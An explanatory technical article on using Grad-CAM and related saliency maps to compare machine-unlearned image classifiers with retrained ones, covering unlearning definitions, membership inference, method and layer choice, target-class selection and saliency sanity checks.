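# Comparing saliency maps of unlearned and retrained vision models

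## The retrained network as the standard, and what a saliency map adds

Machine unlearning alters a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on some part of its data. The usual standard for comparison is a second model, trained from scratch on the remaining data. For image classifiers, which give a picture a score for each class in a fixed list, most checks compare the two models' outputs. Another check compares their saliency maps, which are heatmaps that score how much each region of a picture contributed to the output for a chosen class.

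### Why a trained network has to forget

The best-known motive for unlearning is legal. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, the right to erasure ("right to be forgotten"), requires organisations to erase a person's data without undue delay on certain grounds. These include unlawful processing and withdrawn consent where no other lawful basis remains, according to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*. In *What happens if an AI model is developed with unlawfully processed personal data* (2024), the law firm Fox Rothschild lists deletion of the whole model among the measures open to European regulators, who may take the possibility of retraining into account.

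Other motives for unlearning are unrelated to privacy. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Boundary Unlearning*, mention training data that is outdated, mistaken or poisoned by an attacker. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Machine Unlearning*, add bias. For example, a system that screens job applications may have learned to use gender or race as a cue, and its owner wants to remove that cue.

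Deleting the files does not solve this, because training has already changed the network's weights, the millions of numbers that determine its behaviour. A deleted example leaves its trace there, and someone who can only query the model can often recover it, as Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) point out in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*. The weights also contain no separate entry for each example that could be deleted. Training uses the data in small random batches, and every update builds on the ones before it, so the effect of one photograph is spread across the weights and everything the network learned afterwards.

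### Three models and two sets

A 2023 competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference used the example of a network trained to estimate people's ages from photographs of their faces. Some of those people then ask for their data to be removed. Their photographs are the *forget set*, and the remaining training photographs are the *retain set*. The *original model* is the network trained on both. The *retrained model* (which some papers call the oracle) has the same architecture but is trained from scratch on the retain set alone. The *unlearned model* is the original model with its weights changed to remove the influence of the forget set, using less computation than retraining would.

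Exact unlearning produces what retraining without the deleted examples would have produced. In their report on the competition, *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) explain that the only known way to achieve this for deep networks is to retrain them, in whole or in part. Partial retraining relies on dividing the training data among several smaller models, so that a deletion request requires retraining only the models trained on the deleted examples. If the requests include examples from every model's share of the data, all the models must be retrained.

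Approximate unlearning starts from the original model and adjusts it. One method, gradient ascent, trains on the forget set to raise the error instead of lowering it. Another continues training on the forget set with random labels. The simplest continues training on the retain set alone and relies on the model gradually forgetting the rest. A few approximate methods have a mathematical guarantee, but most of the proofs assume a convex loss, roughly an error surface with a single valley, which deep networks do not have. The advantage of approximate methods is speed. In *SalUn*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023) removed a tenth of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, from ResNet-18, a mid-sized network. Retraining took 43 minutes, and their approximate method took under three.

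The retrained model serves as the standard because it was trained without the forget set, which therefore cannot have influenced its weights. Whatever it still gets right about the forgotten pictures comes from training on other pictures. However, the comparison requires retraining, which unlearning is supposed to avoid. It is therefore mainly a way to test unlearning methods on networks small enough to train twice, and much less a way to certify a particular large model after a particular unlearning request.

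### Classes, samples, features and tasks

How the retrained model should look depends heavily on what is in the forget set. In *class forgetting*, the forget set holds every example of one class. Face recognition is the natural case, since each class is one person, and removing a person from the system removes the whole class. In *sample forgetting*, the forget set holds scattered examples from many classes, and other examples of those classes remain in the training data.

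The target accuracy on the forgotten pictures is opposite for class forgetting and sample forgetting. After class forgetting, a retrained classifier never labels a picture of the missing class correctly, because it never learned that label. Chen and colleagues measured 0% accuracy on the forgotten class for their retrained networks. After sample forgetting, the retrained model does about as well on the forgotten pictures as on any others it has not seen. In *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues (2026) withheld 5,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures at random. Their retrained model labelled 86.32% of the withheld pictures correctly, against 85.91% of the ordinary test pictures, so an unlearned model that mislabelled all 5,000 would be far from matching it.

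Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, argue that the field has confused two goals. They use "untraining" for removing the influence of particular examples, and "unlearning" for removing the whole concept those examples illustrate. The goals coincide when the forget set contains every training example of the concept, as in class forgetting. If it contains only some of them, a model retrained without the forget set still knows the concept, so matching that model is the wrong aim if the goal is to remove the concept. A lesser problem arises when the original model had not memorised the forgotten examples. Retraining without them then changes very little, so a procedure that does nothing comes close to the standard.

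Researchers also discuss forgetting a *feature*, such as the gender cue in the screening system, or a *task*. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a household robot that helps a patient through treatment and should forget how to do so once the patient has recovered. The retrained standard is harder to apply in these cases because it presupposes a definite set of examples to leave out. Triantafillou and colleagues concede that there may be no natural set for something as general as edge detection.

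### Why the definition compares distributions

Train the same network twice on the same data and the two results differ, because training begins from random weights and takes the data in random order. "The" retrained model is really one draw from a large population of possible retrained models. An unlearned model that differs from it in some respect may differ no more than a second retrained model would. The formal definition therefore compares two populations: the networks that retraining tends to produce, and the networks that training followed by unlearning tends to produce. In the version that both papers led by Triantafillou use, which borrows from differential privacy (a mathematical theory of how much a result can reveal about any one person's data), an unlearning procedure satisfies (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set *R* of possible weight settings,

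Pr[retrained ∈ *R*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[unlearned ∈ *R*] + δ

Pr[unlearned ∈ *R*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained ∈ *R*] + δ

Setting both ε and δ to zero forces the two populations to be identical, which is exact unlearning. With δ at zero and ε at 0.1, any set of networks is at most about 11% more likely to come from one procedure than from the other. At ε = 50, the permitted factor is around 5 × 10²¹, so the inequality constrains nothing.

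Nobody can check this directly for a deep network, because it has millions of weights and the check would need an enormous sample of networks. The organisers of the NeurIPS competition applied the formal definition more coarsely, by comparing the models' outputs. They produced many retrained and many unlearned models, fed each forgotten photograph to all of them, and recorded a single number per model, based on its confidence in the correct answer. If some simple rule could sort those numbers into "retrained" and "unlearned", the unlearning had left a detectable difference.

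### The output tests, and the worry they leave

Most papers make an even simpler comparison, of accuracy, using one or a few networks of each kind. *Forget accuracy* is the share of the forget set that a model labels correctly, and *retain accuracy* is the same share for the retain set. Papers usually also report accuracy on new test pictures, to detect general damage. The target in each case is the retrained model's figure. Overshooting it also counts as a failure, because a forget accuracy far below the retrained model's is a sign that somebody has tampered with those examples.

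A *membership inference attack* guesses from a model's outputs whether a given example was in its training data. It works because networks tend to be more confident about pictures they trained on. Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues describe the protocol that they took over from Fan and colleagues: train a small classifier to tell retain pictures from test pictures by the model's top confidence, run it on the forget set, and report the share that it labels as never seen. In Fan and colleagues' experiment with a tenth of CIFAR-10, that share was only 12.88% for the retrained model. The attack, in other words, took about seven in eight pictures for training data when the network had never met them. As an absolute measure this is poor. As a comparison it still tells the models apart, since continued training on the retain set scored 2.70% and random relabelling 37.36%, missing the retrained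 figure on either side. (Readers should check the direction of the scale before comparing papers. Chen and colleagues report the attack's success rate, where a high figure means that the data has *not* gone.)

The tests can disagree. When Chen and colleagues continued training on the retain set, forget accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.22%, which looks like a clean removal, yet the attack still succeeded at a high rate. Sarmasarkar and colleagues built a stronger attack. They repeatedly made a network learn and then unlearn a random half of a pool of data batches, and tried to guess from the result which half it was. For approximate methods without a guarantee, their evidence often put ε above 50. Their attacker knows the network's starting weights and the order of the data, which is more than most real attackers would know, but values that large would still be high after a considerable discount.

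Researchers disagree about whether membership inference applies to class forgetting. Chen and colleagues use it there. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) set it aside as irrelevant, because when a whole class is forgotten, the question is whether someone can recover the knowledge, not whether a given picture was in the training set. That seems right about the purpose of class forgetting, but it leaves little besides accuracy for evaluating it.

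Accuracy measures only a network's final answers, so it can miss what the network retains internally. In an image classifier, a long stack of layers turns the picture into a list of numbers, its *features*, and a short final stage, the *head*, turns those features into class scores. An unlearning procedure could adjust the head so that the forgotten class never gets the highest score, and leave the features unchanged. Forget accuracy would drop to zero, but the network would still separate the forgotten class from the others internally. A new head might then bring the class back, which Gao and colleagues go on to test. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Unlearning*, use the term *weak unlearning* for methods that match only the retrained model's final outputs and guarantee nothing about the parameters inside.

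### What the map is for

A saliency map assigns each region of an image a number for how much it contributed to a network's score for a given class, and displays the numbers as colours over the image. Grad-CAM, the usual method in this literature, computes them from the activity of one of the network's inner layers and from how the class score responds to that activity, information that an accuracy figure leaves out.

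Suppose that two face-recognition networks both fail to name a woman who has left the system. One of them never trained on her photographs. The other did, and still extracts the shape of her eyes and mouth as it always has, but an altered head sends the result to somebody else's name. Forget accuracy is zero for both. The hope behind the map is that the second network would give itself away, with the heat still sitting on her eyes. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) describes its own use of Grad-CAM as examining "what evidence it relies on before and after unlearning", "it" being the model. A before-and-after pair, however, can show only that the map moved. To tell whether it moved to the right place takes the retrained model, and so the question becomes: *on the same images, do the unlearned model's scores depend on the same regions as the retrained model's?*

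### "Attention" and "saliency" in other senses

Papers on unlearning often call these heatmaps attention maps. Chen and colleagues use the term for heatmaps of faces run through a ResNet-50, citing Grad-CAM. *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning with Proxy Adversarial Data Generation* (2025) also uses it, and treats "random attention" on forgotten faces as a sign of success. *Efficient Machine Unlearning via Influence Approximation* (2025) calls its pictures activation maps but still describes shifts in the model's attention.

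The word "attention" can be confused with the attention weights of a transformer. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches, and its attention weights determine how much each patch takes from every other patch. The network computes these weights whenever it runs, whereas an analyst produces a saliency map afterwards to explain a chosen class. A ResNet-50 in its standard form has no attention weights, so an "attention map" of one can only be a saliency map. A saliency map records only how one score depends on different parts of the image, according to one particular formula, so the word is also misleading because it suggests that the network looked at the eyes and then looked away.

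"Saliency" has a second use. SalUn, the method of Fan and colleagues, is short for saliency unlearning, and its *weight saliency* ranks parameters rather than pixels. The method computes how strongly an error measure on the forget set responds to each weight and marks the weights whose response exceeds a threshold. Fan and colleagues found the median good enough as a threshold, which marks half the weights. The marks form a list of ones and zeros, one for each weight, computed over the whole forget set at once. Unlearning then changes only the marked weights. This list guides the unlearning rather than testing its result, and a paper on saliency unlearning need not include any image heatmaps.

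## Computing the map: method, layer and class

To compute a Grad-CAM map, an analyst chooses a picture, a layer of the network and a class. To compare two models, the analyst makes the same choices for both and scales their maps the same way. Matching the class is the hard part because, after class forgetting, the retrained model has never learned the class that the forgotten pictures show.

### Grad-CAM step by step

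A convolutional network passes small filters over the picture, layer after layer. Each filter produces a *feature map*, or channel, which is a grid of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern occurs. Here, Aₖ(i, j) is the value of channel *k* in row *i* and column *j*, *Z* is the number of cells in the grid, and *y* is the network's score for the chosen class, called the *target class*.

The computation starts by running the network on the picture as usual to get the channels and the score. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the score before softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities that add up to one. This matters after unlearning because the gradient of a probability shrinks along with the probability, so a script that uses probabilities will give a faint or blank raw map for any class that the network has almost ruled out.

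Next comes the gradient of the score with respect to each cell: how fast *y* would rise if that cell's value rose slightly. Averaging these gradients over the grid gives one weight per channel:

αₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

The map is the weighted sum of the channels, with negative totals set to zero (an operation known as ReLU):

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ)

ReLU keeps only the cells that raise the score on balance. When Selvaraju and colleagues used the maps to draw boxes around objects in ImageNet photographs, the boxes were wrong for 59.65% of the pictures with ReLU and 74.98% without it.

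The result is a coarse grid, which software enlarges to the size of the picture by bilinear interpolation, blending smoothly between neighbouring cells. This assumes that each cell depends on the part of the picture it covers. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls the same assumption in an older method "a huge leap of trust", but a defensible one, because convolutional networks roughly preserve positions from layer to layer. A cell late in a deep network can still depend on a much wider area. Finally, the software rescales the values to run from 0 to 1.

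### A worked example

In a small example, a layer has two channels on a 2×2 grid. Channel 1 responds to wheels and has a 4 at top left. Channel 2 responds to headlights and has a 4 at bottom right. Every other cell is zero. The head averages each channel over the grid, giving 1 for each. It then multiplies these averages by its "automobile" weights, 1 and 0.25, and adds the results to get an automobile score of 1.25.

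Raising any cell of channel 1 by one unit raises both that channel's average and the score by 0.25, so all four gradients and their average, α₁, are 0.25. The same calculation gives channel 2 a weight of 0.25 ÷ 4 = 0.0625. Multiplying each channel by its weight gives 0.25 × 4 = 1 at top left and 0.0625 × 4 = 0.25 at bottom right, with zeros elsewhere.

The two values add up to 1.25, which is the score. In a network with this kind of head, a Grad-CAM map of the last convolutional layer (before ReLU) divides the score exactly among the cells, apart from any constant the head adds. Selvaraju and colleagues prove in general that the Grad-CAM weights equal the head's weights up to the factor 1/Z, so Grad-CAM reduces to its predecessor, class activation mapping (CAM), which uses the head's weights directly. ResNets and DenseNets, two standard families of image classifier, end in average pooling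 and a single linear layer, so the result covers them.

### What scaling to the maximum hides

Suppose unlearning divides both automobile weights by 100. The score drops from 1.25 to 0.0125, and the values in the raw map drop to 0.01 and 0.0025. Dividing by the maximum turns these back into 1 and 0.25, so the picture is the same as before unlearning, although the class has lost 99% of its score. A change to the constant in the head is even harder to detect. A large negative constant can push automobile below every other class without changing even the raw map, because the constant doesn't affect the gradient.

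Tests by Selvaraju and colleagues show that the raw values are informative. They computed maps for a network's five most likely classes in each picture and rejected a class as absent if its map's highest raw value fell below a threshold. With correct rejections counted as hits, Grad-CAM was right 70.58% of the time, against 60.30% for a rival method. Dividing each map by its own maximum makes this test impossible, because every map then peaks at 1.

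The easy remedy is to report the raw peak beside each map. To compare the original and unlearned models, an analyst can also divide their maps of the same picture by one shared number. This works less well with the retrained model, because separately trained networks may differ in the overall size of their scores. For comparisons with the retrained model, it is safer to express each model's peak as a fraction of its typical peak on retained pictures.

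Papers also scale maps differently. *MinMaxCAM* (2021) gives the common min-max formula, which subtracts the map's lowest value and divides by its range. For raw values of 1, 0, 0 and −1, this formula gives 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the two cells that contribute nothing receive half the maximum heat. Applying ReLU and then dividing by the maximum gives 1, 0, 0 and 0.

If unlearning turns the automobile weights into −1 and −0.25, the weighted sum is negative wherever it is not zero, so ReLU removes everything and the map is blank. In *GradCam*, a PyTorch forum thread about an all-zero map, a respondent suggests mostly negative gradients as a possible cause. A blank map does not prove forgetting. In the example, the network still detects the wheel and the headlight, but they now lower the class score. Selvaraju and colleagues describe a variant that reverses the sign of the gradients and so highlights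 the regions whose removal would raise the score. Here it gives 1 and 0.25 again. The variant takes very little computation and seems worth running whenever the ordinary map of an unlearned model is blank.

### What the alternatives change

*HiResCAM* multiplies each cell's value by that cell's own gradient, without averaging the gradients first, and then sums over the channels. In the worked example all the gradients within a channel are equal, so the result is the same as Grad-CAM's. Draelos and Carin (2020) prove in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* that this holds for every network that ends in average pooling and one linear layer. Switching from Grad-CAM to HiResCAM therefore doesn't change the map on the last layer of a standard ResNet.

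The two methods differ when the head has a separate weight for each cell. Suppose channel 1 has weight 0 at top left and 1 in the other three cells. The wheel at top left then contributes nothing to the score, and HiResCAM puts 0 there. Grad-CAM averages the four weights to 0.75, multiplies by 4 and puts 3 there. Draelos and Carin altered a ResNet and a DenseNet to have such a head and measured how far Grad-CAM's maps were from the locations the networks had used. The average distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes. For HiResCAM it was zero by construction. Paid raters comparing the ResNet's maps side by side judged Grad-CAM's highlight larger for most classes (for dogs, 71% of the time against 14%). Large patches overlap more easily than small ones, so on such networks Grad-CAM could make an unlearned and a retrained model look more alike than they are. For networks ending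 in several fully connected layers, such as the older VGG family, neither method has a guarantee.

*LayerCAM* also works cell by cell, but discards negative gradients first. It again gives the same result for the worked example. The results differ if a third channel also holds a 4 at top left and has a weight of −0.25. Grad-CAM subtracts that channel's contribution and gives 0.75 there, while LayerCAM ignores the channel and still gives 1. LayerCAM may therefore understate the change if an unlearning procedure suppresses a class by adding evidence against it. The method is attractive because it is useful at earlier layers, as discussed below.

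*Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) addresses Grad-CAM's tendency to underweight small regions. It gives a toy case of three channels whose patterns cover 15, 4 and 2 cells of an 80-cell grid. The gradient is 1 on each pattern and 0 elsewhere, so Grad-CAM's weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, and the smallest pattern almost disappears from the map. For the same reason, Grad-CAM can miss some of the dogs in a picture of several. Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average of the gradients with a weighted sum of the positive ones, and derives the weighting from second and third derivatives of the exponential of the score. In the 2×2 example, this raises the weaker region's scaled value from 0.25 to 0.33, while the stronger region stays at 1. The method is a reasonable choice for pictures with several instances of the class, but its raw values are a poor guide to strength because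 the exponential multiplies the whole map and magnifies any difference in score between two models.

*Score-CAM* uses no gradients. *Towards Efficient Target-Level Machine Unlearning Based on Essential Graph* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes it as using each channel to mask the picture, running the network on the masked picture, and taking the resulting score for the target class as the channel's weight. In the example, channel 1's weight would be the automobile score the network gives to a picture of the wheel alone, which can't be calculated from just the grid and the head weights. Score-CAM needs one run per channel, and the last stage of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels, whereas Grad-CAM needs one forward run and part of a backward one.

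*SIDU*, short for similarity difference and uniqueness, also masks the picture with the channels. It gives a mask more weight if the network's whole output for the masked picture is close to its output for the full picture and different from its outputs for the other masks. Pujol Vidal, Johansen and colleagues (2024) used SIDU in *Verifying Machine Unlearning with Explainable AI* on harbour-camera images, with a network that counts objects and has no class scores. They preferred it to gradient methods because a region can strongly influence a prediction and still have a gradient of zero. SIDU has no target class, so for a classifier it cannot separate the evidence for automobile from the evidence for truck.

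*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) starts from the class score and passes it back through the network to the pixels, dividing it at each layer among the inputs according to their contributions. In the worked example, its first steps would again assign 1 to the wheel and 0.25 to the headlight. The shares are meant to add up to the score, a property that *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists as completeness, so the map keeps its overall strength until it is rescaled. The usual complaint is that the maps are noisy, and Draelos and Carin say that pixel-level maps of this family look like white noise and in practice hardly vary with the class. *Towards Natural Machine Unlearning* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless uses LRP for its attention maps, so they are not directly comparable with the Grad-CAM heatmaps that Chen and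 colleagues also call attention maps.

For a ResNet, Grad-CAM at the last layer is a sound default, with raw peaks reported. For other networks, HiResCAM is a sensible addition. None of these formulas guarantees that a map depends much on what the network has learned, but randomisation tests can check whether it does.

### Choosing the layer

The last convolutional layer is the usual choice. Selvaraju and colleagues argue that it offers the best compromise between meaning and position because its channels respond to things like object parts and it still has a spatial grid. On VGG-16 and AlexNet, their maps located a cat progressively less well at earlier layers. On a 200-layer ResNet, the maps changed little between most neighbouring layers, but more where the network reduced the size of its grid.

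*Bagging Regional Classification Activation Maps for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2022) reports the same decline across the four stages of a ResNet. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ maps from the first two stages were noisier. Even a method designed for intermediate layers scored 30.97% lower at the first stage than at the fourth on a measure of how well its map separates the object from the background.

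An earlier layer is still worth trying because the last layer's grid is coarse. A standard ResNet-50 reduces a picture of 224×224 pixels to 7×7 cells, each standing for a square 32 pixels wide. The problem is worse for CIFAR-10, whose pictures are only 32×32. A standard ResNet-18 would reduce one of these to a single cell, and the map would be one uniform colour. Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues changed the first layers of their ResNet-18 to shrink the picture less, which leaves a 4×4 grid at the end. A last-layer heatmap from that network has 16 values spread over 1,024 pixels. Its smooth contours come from interpolation, so their fine detail is not worth interpreting.

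*LayerCAM* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues) reports reliable maps from shallow as well as deep layers. *Relevance-CAM* weights the channels with LRP instead of gradients, because gradients become noisy at intermediate layers. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps can also differ at these layers, even in a ResNet, because the gradients within a channel no longer have to be equal. *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026) finds the two kinds of map very similar but expects larger differences at intermediate layers.

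The layer also determines which parts of the network the comparison covers. A last-layer map of a ResNet combines the final features with the head's weights. A map from an earlier layer combines that layer's features with gradients that have passed through every later layer, so a difference between two models could come from the features or the gradients. The analyst should use the same layer in both models and choose it before seeing any maps.

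Software options need the same care. pytorch-grad-cam's *Introduction*, the guide to a common library for these methods, explains that the library averages the maps if the user names several layers. One of its two smoothing options averages over flipped and brightened copies of the picture, which has the effect of "better centering the CAM around the objects". This suits an illustration but is risky in a comparison, because it may shift both models' maps towards the same object and so raise their agreement.

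### Vision transformers

Grad-CAM can run on a vision transformer even though the network does not end in convolutional channels. The network represents each patch of the picture by a *token*, a list of numbers. A picture of 224×224 pixels with patches 16 pixels wide gives 196 tokens, which the analyst arranges as a 14×14 grid. Each position in the lists then serves as a channel. Many transformers also have tokens that belong to no patch, in particular a *class token* that collects information for the final decision. *Class Activation Map (CAM) Visualization*, a guide for the MMClassification library, notes that some networks also have a distillation token. The analyst must remove these extra tokens before forming the grid.

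In a standard vision transformer, the head uses only the class token, so the patch tokens that leave the last block have no effect on the score. Their gradients are exactly zero, and a map computed from them is blank. The analyst has to use tokens from before the last attention step, where they can still influence the class token. The recommended layer in pytorch-grad-cam is the normalisation layer at the start of the last block. The Swin transformer, which typically ends with 49 tokens in a 7×7 grid, needs a different setting. Gradients in a standard vision transformer can also vary from token to token, so the exact division of the score in the worked example does not apply to it.

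*Attention rollout* uses the attention weights instead. It multiplies them across layers, accounting for skip connections, to estimate how much each patch contributes to the class token. Because the calculation uses no class score, the map is the same for every class, and Cheng et al. (2025) found that neither rollout nor raw attention could distinguish between target classes. Rollout can show whether unlearning changed the flow of information between patches, but not which patches support the truck score, and changes to the head do not affect it.

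Unlike rollout, newer methods produce maps that depend on the class. Leem and Seo collect the gradients from the classification output to each attention layer. *LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2025) takes the gradient of the output with respect to each layer's attention weights and combines the results over all layers. Either would be a better counterpart to Grad-CAM than rollout.

### Which class should the map explain?

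In sample forgetting, the picture's true label can be the target for every model, because all of them have learned the class. The same applies when the forget set is one kind of thing within a broader class. He et al. give the example of forgetting sharks within the class "fish". A network retrained without sharks still has a properly trained fish score.

In class forgetting, if the engineers removed the output for the forgotten class, say automobile, the retrained model has no automobile score to explain. If they kept the output, it never had a positive example, so training lowered the automobile score on every picture. The weights behind that score reflect both this training and their random starting values.

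In the worked example, such a network might have automobile weights of −0.3 for wheels and 0.1 for headlights. The raw map is then −0.3 at top left and 0.1 at bottom right. ReLU removes the first value and scaling turns the second into 1, so the heatmap shows the headlight at full brightness even though the network was never trained on cars. The heatmap of another retrained network, with weights of 0.1 for wheels and −0.3 for headlights, would highlight the wheel.

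#### The forgotten class's score

This rule computes the automobile map for each model. It suits a comparison between the original and the unlearned model, because both have an automobile output that once had real training. Comparing their maps tests whether unlearning moved or weakened the evidence for the class. A comparison with a retrained model has no clear interpretation, because that model's automobile score has no learned meaning, so agreement or disagreement between the maps provides little evidence about forgetting.

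Even when comparing the original model with the unlearned one, a map that highlights an object does not show that the network would still predict its class. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that VGG-16 classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. The probabilities of "boxer" and "tiger cat" fell to about 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁶, but the maps for those two classes still highlighted the dog and the cat. An unlearned model with a forget accuracy of zero could likewise produce a map that clearly highlights the forgotten object.

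#### Each model's own prediction

One option is to target whichever class the model scores highest. This is the default in pytorch-grad-cam when the user sets no target, so a paper that doesn't specify its target class may well have used it. The maps then show which regions support each model's own prediction, which is useful to someone who will deploy the model. This rule works even if one model has fewer outputs than the other.

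The unlearned and retrained models may assign the same picture to different classes. *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram, 2025) reports that networks retrained without a class tend to assign its pictures to a similar class. On CIFAR-10, they mostly classify automobiles as trucks. Many unlearned models do not reproduce this. For each model, the researchers trained a small classifier to recognise trucks from the model's truck score alone, then applied it to the truck scores for automobiles. It accepted 90.10% of automobiles as trucks when the scores came from retrained networks. For unlearned models, the share was 76.65% after continued training on the retain set, 35.18% after random relabelling and 6.51% after SalUn.

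Under the own-prediction rule, the retrained model's map will often explain "truck" while the unlearned model's map explains a different class, so the two maps are not comparable. Selvaraju and colleagues illustrate the problem with one network and one photograph, where the map for "cat" highlights the cat and the map for "dog" highlights the dog. Since changing the target class can change the map even when the network stays the same, a mismatch between maps for different classes is not evidence that unlearning failed.

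Low confidence in the predicted class is another problem. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) finds that unlearned models assign forgotten pictures to retained classes with much lower confidence than they show on pictures that belong to those classes. When the top scores are close, a small change in the weights can change the predicted class and therefore the map. Scaling each map to its maximum hides this uncertainty, because the map for a low-confidence prediction then looks as strong as any other.

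An analyst can restrict the comparison to pictures on which both models predict the same class. This makes the maps comparable, but the sample is no longer representative because it includes only pictures on which the models already agree. The analyst should therefore report the share of pictures kept alongside the result. A small share is itself a sign that the unlearned model behaves differently from the retrained one.

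#### A fixed retained class

The third rule uses one class that both models have learned, such as truck, and computes its map in both models for every forgotten automobile image. Both models' outputs for that class have been trained on positive examples, and both maps concern the same class, so the comparison tests whether the models draw their evidence for "truck" from the same parts of a car. This seems the best of the three rules for comparing an unlearned model with a retrained one after class forgetting.

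The saliency map should be computed for a sensible class. Many automobile pictures contain very little evidence for "frog", so a frog map of them, scaled to its maximum, would be mostly noise. To find the nearest class, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues train a classifier for each retained class on a retrained network's score for that class, as they did for trucks, and choose the class whose classifier accepts the largest number of forgotten pictures. They average over three retrained networks, but the results varied so little that one would be enough. The procedure matched automobile with truck, beaver with shrew in CIFAR-100, and the handwritten digit 8 with 3. It uses only retrained networks, so the unlearned model doesn't influence the choice.

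One class may not suit every picture, since a forgotten face could resemble one colleague from the front and another in profile. The target can then be the retrained model's top class for each picture, applied to both models. This keeps the maps comparable, but the comparison is a little uneven because the retrained model's map is for its top class, while the unlearned model's map may be for a class it scored low. The raw peaks will show where that has happened.

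Explaining a fixed class, such as truck, does not directly show the automobile score, so a network could keep everything it knew about cars while its truck map matched perfectly. Maps of any single score could also differ between two models with identical predictions on every picture. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every class's weights changes the maps but not the probabilities. In the worked example, adding 1 to both weights turns the map from 1 and 0.25 into 2 and 1.25, which scales to 1 and 0.63. Ordinary training probably leaves little of this shared component, but explaining a difference between two scores, such as truck minus ship, cancels it altogether. pytorch-grad-cam accepts such combinations as targets, though both models must have learned both classes.

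## Testing whether the saliency method responds to the network

An edge detector marks the places in a picture where brightness changes sharply, without using a network. If someone used its output as a saliency map, the unlearned and retrained models would have identical maps for every picture, and so would the original model, which has forgotten nothing. A saliency method that mostly traces edges causes the same problem, because every unlearned model then passes the comparison. Before comparing two networks, an analyst therefore has to check that the maps change when the network does.

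Looking at saliency maps is not enough to tell whether they depend on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared the output of an edge detector with saliency maps from Inception v3, a classifier for everyday photographs, and found that some were strikingly similar. People expect an explanation of "bird" to highlight roughly the bird's outline, so a map showing that outline looks right even if the network had nothing to do with it.

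### Random weights

Adebayo and colleagues' main test replaces a network's learned weights with random numbers and computes the map again. A map that stays the same cannot depend on anything the network learned. In the cascading version, they randomised Inception v3 from output to input in 17 steps, until no learned weights remained. In the layer-by-layer version, they randomised a single layer and kept the others as trained, which shows how much a map depends on that layer. They also tested small networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on pictures of clothes.

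They compared the maps before and after randomisation using rank correlation (whether two maps rank the pixels in the same order of importance), with and without the signs of the values. For the photographs, they also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns, and a comparison of edge directions. To calibrate the scores, they compared real gradient maps of 50 photographs with noise. All four averages were within 0.002 of zero, so a score well above zero after randomisation means something in the map has survived.

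Plain gradients, which mark each pixel by how strongly the class score responds to it, changed with the weights and passed. Grad-CAM also passed in Adebayo and colleagues' tests. Guided backpropagation, which computes the same gradients but discards negative values at every ReLU on the way back to the pixels, failed because its maps stayed the same however much of the network was random. For a network that estimated children's ages from bone X-rays, the guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from that of a completely random network. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map to get finer detail, also failed.

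Integrated gradients and gradient × input, which both multiply gradients by pixel values, gave mixed results. The bird remained visible in their maps after several blocks of random weights, and the unsigned scores stayed high, but the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost at once. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) computed integrated gradients with and without the multiplication. Without it, the maps looked random from the third randomised layer onwards, and SSIM was about half as high. Much of the structure that survived randomisation therefore came from the input image.

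Adebayo and colleagues use a network with one 3×3 filter, a ReLU and a sum over the whole image to explain why edges appear in saliency maps. For a given filter, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby filter outputs are positive. In a uniform area that pattern is the same everywhere, so the gradient is too. At an edge the pattern changes and a line appears in the map, even if the filter is random.

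Whether Grad-CAM passes this test depends on the similarity score used. On SSIM, its maps stayed as similar to the originals as those of the two guided methods, probably because smooth maps with large areas of low saliency resemble each other. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) fully randomised a vision transformer for medical images, and the network's built-in map still had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, although the overlap between the top tenth of patches fell to 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is unreliable for smooth maps without negative values, such as Grad-CAM's. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) likewise found that ordinary correlation stayed higher than rank correlation as the weights became random.

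### Random labels

In their second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained networks until the networks reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network can only memorise, so it does no better than guessing on new pictures. They then compared its saliency maps of test pictures with those of a normally trained network.

Plain gradients changed substantially, and Grad-CAM's highlights became more disconnected. The guided backpropagation maps also changed visibly but still gave positive importance to most of the digit, so a viewer could easily have accepted them as explanations of a working classifier.

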